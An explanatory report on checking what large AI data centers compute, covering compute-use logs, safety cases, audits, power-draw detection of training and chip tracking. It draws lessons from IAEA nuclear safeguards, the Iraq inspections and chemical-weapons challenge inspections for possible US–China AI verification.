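# Audits, safety cases and compute-use logs as checks on large AI data centers

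## What there is to check at a large AI data center

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings close together, that holds computers specialized for AI. Companies use these sites to train AI models, which means adjusting them on large amounts of data until they do their tasks well. They also use the sites to run finished models for users, which engineers call inference. The biggest sites cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments, customers and rival companies have reasons to want assurances about what the chips compute, which jobs they never run, whether the companies report accidents, and whether they test their models as promised. Outsiders can see very little of this. Independent audits, safety cases and logs of compute use are three ways to back these assurances with evidence.

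The data center is a natural place to check because chips are hard to hide and impossible to copy, whereas data and algorithms fit on a disk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that training the most capable models takes large numbers of chips, that the chips sit in a physical place where someone can count them, and that only a few companies have enough of them.

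### Inside the facility

A large AI data center does its computing on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a leading model takes more FLOP than one chip could perform in a thousand years, so developers split the job over many thousands of accelerators. These exchange intermediate results after every step, which requires a very fast internal network. Inference can run on much smaller groups of chips, each handling separate requests. Slower links, usually optical fiber, connect the site to the outside. They carry training data and users' requests in, and answers and copies of trained models out.

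Stargate Abilene, in Texas, ranks second among known AI data centers by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of such sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on November 1, 2026, gives a cost of $31.2 billion and a capacity equal to about 1.02 million H100s, an older Nvidia accelerator used as a unit of comparison. The site has fewer physical chips than that because each newer chip counts as more than one H100. According to Crusoe (2025), the company that designed and built the site, each of the eight buildings has room for up to 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on one network, which would make about 400,000 in all.

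The computing hardware alone can draw 824 megawatts, slightly more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. A 1.2-gigawatt connection to the Texas grid supplies the site, and a fact sheet from Oracle (2025) describes gas turbines that will serve as backup. Liquid circulating in a closed loop cools the chips.

Several companies share the roles at Abilene. Crusoe reported in May 2025 that it put up the buildings with money from two investment firms. Oracle owns the chips and rents them out through its cloud service. OpenAI is the cloud customer and also the developer, meaning the company that trains and releases the models. The word "operator", for the company that runs the data center, is ambiguous here because one company can run the building while another runs the cloud service inside it. Other sites divide the roles differently. In Epoch AI's table of owners and users, Meta both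 owns and uses its Prometheus site, while SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis and shares them with the AI companies Cursor and Anthropic.

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about a data center's size. Epoch AI estimates power from satellite images, visible cooling equipment, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the November figure for Abilene is partly a guess. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI used the time an earlier building took to infer that the last two had started up. None of these methods shows what the chips are doing. One site can run many jobs at once for several customers, and it looks the same from above whichever jobs are running.

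### Four kinds of claim

Outsiders might want an operator to sign four kinds of claims. The examples below are invented, but a license, contract or treaty could require claims like them.

| Claim | A sentence an operator might sign | Who holds most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared use | From January to March, Customer A used Building 3 to train one language model, with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. | The cloud provider and the customer |
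| Exclusion of restricted workloads | In 2026 no customer based outside the United States received more than 10²⁵ FLOP at this site. | The cloud provider |
| Incident reporting | We told the regulator of every serious safety or security incident here within 72 hours of discovering it. | Staff of the operator and of its customers |
| Evaluation commitments | We serve no model to the public until its developer has completed the tests in its published safety policy. | The developer |

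Declared use is the best documented of the things to check. Cloud providers record which customers had which chips because they need to bill them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes this monitoring as already partly in operation. But a bill covers only chips and hours. The customer holds the code, training data and model, and guards them as its most valuable secrets. If one customer rents a whole building and schedules its own jobs, the provider's allocation record may contain only one entry.

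A restricted workload is a job that a law, license or agreement forbids or limits at the facility. To show that nobody ran one, the provider needs the same records for every customer and every hour. It also has to verify who its customers are, using identity checks like those banks make, which cover a customer's owners and stated purpose. Software can help tell training from other work, but it is less accurate when a customer splits one job across several providers.

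Incidents are harder to check because no outsider has a list of what went wrong to compare with what the company reported. The evidence is in internal tickets and people's memories, which is why whistleblower protection comes up so often in this field. The operator in the table signs for evaluation commitments without being able to see whether they were met. It may know that a job ran on certain chips on a certain day, but only the developer knows whether that job was a safety test, which version of the model it tested and what the result was.

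### Logs, safety cases and audits

A compute-use log is a record of which chips ran which job, for whom and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how a reviewer could use such logs to work out how much compute each customer of a cloud provider received. The provider would gather its allocation logs, billing records and usage figures for a period and tie them to each customer's identifier. The paper distinguishes total FLOP, the work a customer did over the period, from computing power, the capacity the customer had at a given moment. Total FLOP matters for a limit on training runs, while computing power matters for a limit on how many chips a customer may rent.

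A log is only useful if nobody can change it undetected. One common protection is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, a short fingerprint that changes if that entry changes. The hashes link the entries into a chain, and editing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which auditors replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the record. The chain protects only recorded entries, so it can't reveal a job that nobody logged.

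A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For a data center, the main claim might be that nobody can train a restricted model there unnoticed. The operator would then have to argue for supporting claims, such as that the log covers every chip and that no employee can switch the logging off. Much of a safety case's value comes from putting these assumptions in writing so that others can challenge them, whereas a log alone contains no argument about what its entries prove.

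In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check claims and practices against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for training compute. Evaluation means measuring or analyzing the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it, for example by testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The audits the paper proposes for leading AI companies include both. It also recommends that auditors examine a company's computing hardware and how the company divides it among projects, alongside its models and management. Much of a company's risk could come from a large training run it never announced, and a company that cannot account for its own compute either does not know what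 it is doing or may be misleading the auditor.

When all three checks are used, the logs supply evidence, the operator argues from it in the safety case, and the auditor tests both. For the cap on foreign customers in the table, the log lists the jobs and their sizes. The operator argues in the safety case that the totals stayed under the cap, which assumes that the log is complete and the identity checks work. The auditor recomputes some totals, compares the log with bills and power records, and looks for customers who have misrepresented their identity. An auditor without the log would have only interviews and documents to work from, and if there were no audit, the operator would be assessing its own compliance.

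### Accuracy and completeness

A declaration may be inaccurate or incomplete. Accuracy is easier to check, because the inspector knows from the declaration where to look. Checking completeness requires searching for things the declaration leaves out.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, turn this distinction into a framework with four subgoals. They imagine a Prover, which declares its chips and how it uses them, and a Verifier, which checks the declarations. The Verifier has to establish that:

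- the declared uses happened as declared (subgoal 1.A);
- the declared uses comply with the rules (1.B), since a Prover might honestly declare a forbidden dataset and hope that nobody notices;
- the declared data centers have no large undeclared uses (2.A);
- no large undeclared data centers or scattered collections of chips exist, including hidden clusters inside known sites (2.B).

If all four subgoals are met, every large use of AI chips complies with the rules. But a Prover that wants to cheat needs to beat only one, and it will pick the weakest. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the lowest of the four subgoals' chances. If a Verifier would catch 95% of violations under three of the subgoals and 20% under the fourth, the regime as a whole catches about 20%, and money spent on raising the 95% is wasted. They note an exception for a Prover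 that splits a violation into small pieces across several subgoals.

The framework covers only large-scale use, which Baker and colleagues define as the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. At a site like Abilene, a job using 5,000 of the 400,000 chips would occupy a little over 1% of them. Epoch AI reports that large sites typically average 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a hidden job of that size could fit within the unused capacity without being noticed. Baker and colleagues suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical. That would make the search easier but leave more use unexamined.

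The four claims depend on these subgoals to different degrees. A claim that a certain customer trained a certain model depends mainly on 1.A. A claim that nobody ran a restricted workload at the site also depends on 2.A. If a whole company or country makes that claim, it depends on 2.B as well, which inspecting a single known site cannot settle. Incident reports and evaluation commitments fall partly outside the framework, since its rules concern models, data and code, but they can be incomplete in the same way. Every incident report may be true while the worst incident goes unreported. A developer may test its flagship model carefully and run a riskier one internally, an error that Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness.

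### Error and deception

A false or incomplete declaration can be a mistake or a lie, and the two call for different checks. If a billing system assigns a job to the wrong customer, it leaves traces in other records, and an auditor who compares a sample of them has a good chance of finding the mismatch. An operator who means to deceive will make those records agree, so the auditor needs evidence that the operator could not have written. Brundage and colleagues base their assurance levels on this difference. The two lower levels can catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. The two higher levels aim to address deliberate deception, but Brundage and colleagues judge them not yet feasible.

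How well power metering detects training can depend on whether the operator tries to hide it. Chips that train a model together work in step, so the facility's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts, and tested it on simulated data. When the operator claimed to be running only inference but did nothing to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways of hiding training that they then tested, seven failed. The eighth, extreme variation in the amount of work per step, concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations.

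Observing for a full day recovered much of the loss, with the detector catching at least 87% of such runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, an operator hiding a run also needed 93–267% more compute to bring the model to the same quality. These results are encouraging for a cheap device that does not rely on the operator's honesty, though it may work less well in a real facility with batteries and mixed workloads than in a simulated one. A meter can also detect that training took place without showing who did it or what the model was for.

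Evidence from inside the chip could resolve more questions. Some accelerators can already produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about what the chip is or what software it runs. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes extending this to a whole data center, with cameras and access controls that third parties can check, so that an operator could prove claims about its configuration without handing over its models. The components exist, but piecemeal and without common standards. Experts disagree about whether they would withstand a government determined to cheat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported in 2025 that expert estimates for achieving hardware checks that strong ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

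## Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections

Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice checking on governments that may be determined to cheat. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian nuclear material to detect attempts to make weapons from it, and calls these checks safeguards. Countries that join the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

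### Accounting for nuclear material

A country starts by declaring its nuclear sites and materials. For each site, it describes the layout, the quantity and flow of the material, and how the operator accounts for it. Inspectors compare this description with the building, divide the plant into zones and choose the points where the operator must measure whatever enters or leaves. The operator keeps a ledger for each zone. It also measures all the material on hand, often once a year, and inspectors check the result by counting items, weighing containers and taking samples.

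The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the equation for comparing the ledger with the measured stock:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out, and PE is the stock measured at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for", the difference between what should be there and what is. Here is a year at an invented plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium:

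| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Measured at the start (PB) | 200 |
| Received (X) | 1,000 |
| Shipped (Y) | 950 |
| Expected at the end | 250 |
| Measured at the end (PE) | 246.5 |
| Unaccounted for (MUF) | 3.5 |

The 3.5 kg of plutonium could be missing without any theft, because some material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has an error. The glossary gives the expected error of the whole balance at a plutonium fuel plant as 0.5%, expressed as a standard deviation. For the 1,000 kg that passed through, that is 5 kg, so a gap of 3.5 kg is within the expected error.

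The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. Suppose a thief takes 8 kg from the invented plant over the year, and that measurement errors follow a normal distribution. An inspector who tolerates a 5% rate of false alarms will raise an alarm when the gap exceeds about 8.2 kg, and so will detect the theft slightly less than half the time. The chance of detection reaches 95% only when the thief takes about 16.5 kg, or two significant quantities. At a plant that handles only 100 kg a year, the same 8 kg would stand out immediately.

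A careful cheat can take amounts small enough to fall within the measurement error. The glossary lists other tricks, such as overstating shipments, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing fuel with dummies. Most reactors are easier to check because their fuel comes in separate, identifiable assemblies. At these reactors, the unexplained remainder should be exactly zero, and any other result calls for an investigation.

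How often inspectors need to look depends on how quickly a country could turn stolen material into weapon parts. The glossary's estimates are 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1–3 months for material in spent fuel and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) says it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

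Inspectors use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records who came near it. If both are in order, inspectors can rely on the previous measurement. According to Xinhua, the agency maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025.

In Iran the agency has lost this continuity. It estimates that before the 2025 war Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not conclude that no material had gone missing. In June its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that returning inspectors would first aim to check whether the seals were intact (Kelly 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, Reuters). An agency that can withhold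 its conclusion gives the inspected country a reason to cooperate, even though the agency can't compel cooperation.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Material accounting covers only what a country has declared. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research center twice a year. The declared areas took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), a first-hand account by a former member of the agency's Iraq team. Inspectors had no routine access to the rest. The agency was unaware until after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq was running a secret weapons program. According to the Washington Institute, the program cost $10–15 billion and employed about 20,000 people.

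After the war the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq. The first team arrived in May 1991 and found bombed buildings that Iraqis had stripped of equipment, with signs of burned records. At Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electrical supply far too large for that purpose. Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium electromagnetically. American specialists who had worked on calutrons during the Second World War helped interpret the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya.

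A second team went to the military camp where the magnets had been taken, but guards refused to let it in. When it got in three days later, the magnets were gone. The inspectors then made an unannounced visit to another camp. While guards held them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. Days later, Iraq declared its enrichment work and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it imported from Brazil, Niger and Portugal.

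The inspectors made their breakthrough using intelligence from governments, evidence of a suspicious power supply and surprise visits, none of which was part of routine safeguards. They also had the backing of a Security Council that had just authorized a war. Data center inspectors are unlikely to have such backing.

### Wider access and the state-level approach

The IAEA responded with a reform plan called Programme 93+2. According to the IAEA, it could introduce some of the reforms under its existing authority, including the use of satellite images and environmental sampling, in which inspectors collect dust and other traces for analysis. Others required new legal powers, and the agency's board approved a model agreement for these, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A country that signs it has to provide information about, and access to, every part of its nuclear industry from mines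 to waste.

An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* argues that the agency could have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if it had had these powers in 1991. That seems right for Tuwaitha, where inspectors were already present. It is less clear that the powers would have helped at Tarmiya, because someone would first have had to suspect a transformer factory of nuclear work.

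The agency also changed how it decides where to look. Under its "state-level approach", analysts list the plausible routes by which a particular country could obtain one significant quantity. One route might start with declared spent fuel, pass through secret processing at a declared plant and end with conversion to metal at a hidden one. They plan inspections to cover the steps on each route, without judging whether the country intends to take it. If a country has the Additional Protocol in force and the agency finds no sign of diversion or hidden activity, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

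This planning method transfers well to AI. A developer that wanted to train a forbidden model could rent declared chips under a false description, assemble smuggled chips in a warehouse, or combine several small sites. Inspectors who visited only the largest data centers would miss the warehouse and the small sites. The method also fits Baker and colleagues' point that a cheat will choose the weakest part of the system.

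Legal powers can weaken through disuse. In principle, the IAEA has long been able to demand a "special inspection" beyond the usual locations. Kelley, who took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the agency has been reluctant to do so, with only two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Such a demand can cause a diplomatic crisis, so the agency prefers informal "transparency visits" that both sides can describe as voluntary.

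### Finding undeclared AI facilities

The largest AI data centers are very hard to hide, but a smaller cluster might pass for an ordinary industrial building. The computing hardware at the Abilene data center draws about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a cluster of 5,000 chips would need 10 megawatts, which is within the normal range for a factory.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to look for such a site from outside. Satellites can photograph cooling equipment or detect heat. Electricity records can reveal a load that doesn't fit a building's stated purpose, as the supply at Tarmiya did. A government trying to hide a cluster could put it underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or build next to a power plant. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks,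 which seems a fair view of their value against a state that expects to be watched.

Supplier records look more promising. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for following chips through the supply chain instead of hunting for secret buildings. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so inspectors could record chips as they leave the factory and then ask where each one went. Tracking chips would also help with distributed training, in which several sites, each perhaps too small to attract attention, work on one model. Customs data and bank records could expose undeclared purchases. But Iraq built what Thorne calls a highly successful procurement network, and chip smugglers may be able to do the same. Inspectors would also need some kind of amnesty or census to account for chips sold before tracking began.

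People who work on a hidden project may be the best source of information about it. Wasil and colleagues suggest legal protection, secure channels and financial rewards for whistleblowers. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2018 it awarded $83 million to three whistleblowers who had exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews, because a government could stop employees from contacting an inspector. An interviewer can compare the answers of an engineer, an electrician and an accountant, who would all need to tell the same false story.

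Whistleblowers are a stronger check on a secret project when more people know about it. If each insider independently had a 1% chance of speaking up, a project with 200 insiders would have an 87% chance of exposure, and one with 20 would have an 18% chance. But insiders' decisions may not be independent. Iraq's nuclear program had about 20,000 staff and stayed hidden from the IAEA, presumably because they all had the same good reason to be afraid. Automation could weaken this check further by reducing the number of people a secret project needs.

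Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness as unclear. They rate interviews similarly, and caution that better lie-detection technology would be open to abuse. Both methods have an advantage over any sensor because a person can say what a computing job was for.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

An inspector with a tip about a hidden site needs the right to visit it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes this right unusually strong. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any location in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

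The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its border. It then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. In the meantime, inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the two sides agree to extend it.

A chemical company or an army may have legitimate secrets at an inspected site, so the Chemical Weapons Convention allows "managed access". Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can limit sample analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present. They can also have inspectors pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. A country that limits access in these ways must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

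No member state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect, though countries have practiced them in exercises. Managed access is also available in some routine industrial inspections, but there appears to be no public count of how often sites have used it. The lack of known requests for challenge inspections may mean that the threat of one deterred cheating, or that governments avoided accusing one another for fear of retaliation or of being wrong. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013, so deterrence is probably not the whole explanation. The IAEA's rare use of special inspections suggests that reluctance to make accusations is a large part of it.

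Managed access also exists in nuclear inspections, on terms that vary by country. NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the United States can decide when and where to apply it, and that the US version of the protocol excludes activities with direct national security significance. A similar exclusion would leave a serious gap at a data center. If one hall did military work and the next did commercial work, an operator could move a forbidden job into the military hall, where inspectors could not go.

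The most valuable secret a data center would have to shield from inspectors is a model's numerical weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also lists training data, customer data and the question sets that developers use to test models. Inspectors could count chips and examine cabling without seeing any of these. Covering screens and logging off computers would protect the secrets but would also hide the activity that inspectors came to check.

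The chemists' yes-or-no test may be a better model. An inspected company could run an agreed program on its private records, and the inspector would learn only whether a job broke the rule. Cryptographers have techniques for proving that the right program ran on the right data, but applying them to a huge training run would be harder. Scher and Thiergart describe a more direct option, in which inspectors rerun parts of a declared job in a data center that both sides trust. They call building such a data center "a tall order".

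Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that even harmless-looking records, such as data on chip availability and outages, could show how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A rival could also store the data and analyze it later with better AI. Daley therefore asks for "filterability", meaning that inspected parties should be able to verify what inspectors collected and kept, rather than trust them to ignore the rest. He thinks no one has shown that this could work against a hostile state.

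Delay is another problem. Five days can pass between the first notice of a challenge inspection and entry to the site. That may be acceptable for a chemical reactor, which is hard to move and even harder to clean. But a data center operator could erase a model in minutes, or send a copy abroad over a fiber link, without anyone at the gate noticing. Data center inspections would therefore need records that were stored beyond the operator's reach before anyone requested a visit.

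### How far the analogy holds

Chips are in some ways easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, like fuel assemblies, so every chip should be accounted for. Inspectors wouldn't need to examine them all. If 1% of the 400,000 chips declared at a site were missing, inspectors who picked 300 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments gave them access, and the same method could be used for exported chips.

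Knowing where chips are does not show how they have been used. Environmental sampling works in nuclear inspections because tiny particles of enriched uranium can cling to a building for years. Training a forbidden model leaves a chip physically unchanged, and the next job overwrites its memory. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. Some evidence may survive in stored files, electricity bills and people's memories, but the operator controls most of it.

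Permitted and forbidden work overlap in nuclear technology too, so the overlap is a weaker objection than it may seem. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and inspectors distinguish the two by measuring how enriched the product is. For AI, the product is a file. A model might be forbidden because of the amount of computing used to train it, the data it learned from or how it performs on a dangerous task, and an inspector can't determine any of these from the hardware. Daley compares AI clusters to biotechnology, where one fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly because the same equipment has both permitted and forbidden uses.

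Computing time also differs from plutonium in that it can't be stored. An inspector who doubts last month's plutonium figure can weigh the material again, but chip time can't be measured after it has passed. Compute accounting, the attempt to build a material balance for chip-hours, therefore depends on records made while the jobs are running.

AI has no stable equivalent of the significant quantity used in nuclear inspections. The figure for plutonium, 8 kg, reflects physics and manufacturing losses, which change little. A training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could become too generous as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. It would also miss improvements that come from letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer.

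Timeliness may be the hardest part of these inspections to copy. A building with 50,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days, so inspectors who came monthly could arrive after the job was finished. A thief still has to turn stolen plutonium into a weapon and has to steal each significant quantity separately, whereas the owner of a finished model can use it at once and make a thousand copies.

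These differences mostly concern measurement, and the analogy still helps in designing an inspection system. Iraq's example suggests that inspectors need access to whole sites and some way to follow up tips about undeclared ones. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret and destroyed most of the records before inviting inspectors in 1993, which Kelley explains made it much harder to confirm what had happened. His first rule for future disarmament is to keep the evidence until someone has analyzed it thoroughly. At a data center, that would mean agreeing in advance which logs, code and model versions the operator must preserve, and for how long.

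Kelley also warns that inspection rights are hard to recover once inspectors give them up. This is a good argument against starting an AI agreement with token visits in the hope of strengthening them later, although governments may accept nothing more at first.

Arms control also shows how governments decide what level of verification is good enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley explains that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI agreement could treat any conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement is worthless. Supporters would do better to state early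 how large a violation inspectors must catch, how quickly and with what probability.

Governments may not believe the results of even good inspections. Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003, and the IAEA documented that the country no longer had a nuclear program, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

### Verification between the United States and China

These lessons matter most for the United States and China, whose governments have little trust in each other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sharing warnings requires much less access than inspecting data centers.

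*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a November paper from the Safe AI Forum, uses lessons from past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify about AI. It starts from commitments that both sides already want to make. Verification can give each side more confidence that the other is keeping its word, which could help them cooperate on a wider range of risks. Governments would have to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check.

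Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. IAEA inspections seem to belong mainly to the first. The other two could matter more for AI than they did for uranium, because an inspector can see little by looking at a chip. Technical proof has drawn some interest in China as well. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, favors tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data.

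The mechanisms vary in maturity, and Shih and colleagues do not present them as ready for a treaty. They call for more research and testing, and for work with public authorities and industry on arrangements that both countries could accept. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Nuclear test monitoring is an encouraging precedent for developing such tools before a treaty exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley recommends a similar effort for AI, in much shorter cycles.

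## Logging compute use and checking that the totals add up

An auditor needs records from the last six months to determine how a data center was used during that time. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald propose using such records in a "compute provisioning audit". Twice a year, a cloud provider would report the total computing it provided to each customer, either to an accredited auditor or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers US export controls on chips. BIS could use the audit to enforce a cap. For instance, it might let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if the company limits how much computing it sells to customers outside the United States.

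The method builds on *Governing Through the Cloud*, in which Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) described "compute accounting". A customer who rents a cluster gets a limited amount of computing, set by the speed of the chips and the length of the rental. The customer can use it for one big training run, several small ones or inference, and the provider may not know which. But no single job can use more than the total, so a customer who received 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from a provider cannot have trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model there. Scher and Thiergart apply similar reasoning to a whole data center. The operator shows what most of its chip-hours were used for, then argues that too few remain for a forbidden run.

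### What the log contains

A log that supports these calculations needs roughly the following fields. The job is invented.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Customer A, account 1172 | Adding up one customer's jobs |
| Accelerators | 20,000, listed by serial number | Matching the job to the chip inventory |
| Active time | 12 days, with start, end and interruptions | Calculating FLOP |
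| Peak speed and number format | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 16-bit | Calculating FLOP |
| Utilization | 40%, measured | Calculating FLOP |
| Power draw | Hourly average for each server | Checking the other figures |
| Data in and out | Volume, time and destination | Spotting jobs that also use chips elsewhere |
| Declared use | Training a language model | Starting point for checking what the job was |

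Cloud providers already collect most of the data needed to log compute use, according to Heim and colleagues, who interviewed providers and read their privacy policies. Customers can hardly falsify the billing records. Providers also track power use and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters working properly, and some measure how busy each chip is. A customer could distort these measurements by changing how its job runs, though that would probably slow the job down.

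Bills are a coarse record of activity. Providers charge for on-demand machines by the second or the hour, but for reserved machines by the day or the month. A bill for a three-month reservation shows the most computing the customer could have done, which may be far more than it actually did.

### From log entries to a total

For each job, the provider multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of accelerators

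For the job in the table, this gives 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 1,036,800 × 20,000, or about 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If the true utilization was 50%, the same chips, dates and bill would correspond to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

Utilization is also the hardest of the four numbers to check. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. Avellar and Grunewald would let a provider that can't measure utilization assume a default or estimate it from power use. The provider then adds up each customer's jobs, compares the accelerator-hours with the hours it billed, and reports each customer's FLOP with the supporting records.

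The same formula works for a whole site. If 100,000 accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second operate all year at 40% utilization, they perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP is 0.8% of that. The whole site could finish it in under three days, or 5,000 of its chips in about two months. Small effects matter at this scale. Baker and colleagues note that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training run varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

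If the operator's log records 30% utilization for jobs that ran at 40%, it leaves out a quarter of the computing, or about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 31 runs at the EU threshold. Comparing the log with the bills can catch a job that was left out of the log, but it would not reveal this understatement, because every chip-hour is in both.

An auditor can assume the highest plausible utilization instead of relying on the reported figure, which gives an upper limit on how much computing each customer could have done. This works well for customers far below their caps, so the auditor can save closer checks for those near their caps.

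### Which operations count

A chip's peak speed depends on the format in which it stores numbers. Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A log entry that records the wrong format can therefore be off by a factor of two. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the format.

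The guidelines use the same formula as Avellar and Grunewald for estimates based on hardware. They also give a way to estimate the training compute of some large language models from their design:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

One of the guidelines' examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) that learned from 3.3 trillion tokens (pieces of text), which comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. An auditor could compare a developer's estimate like this one with the cloud provider's log of the same job. The two companies would have to coordinate to make false figures agree.

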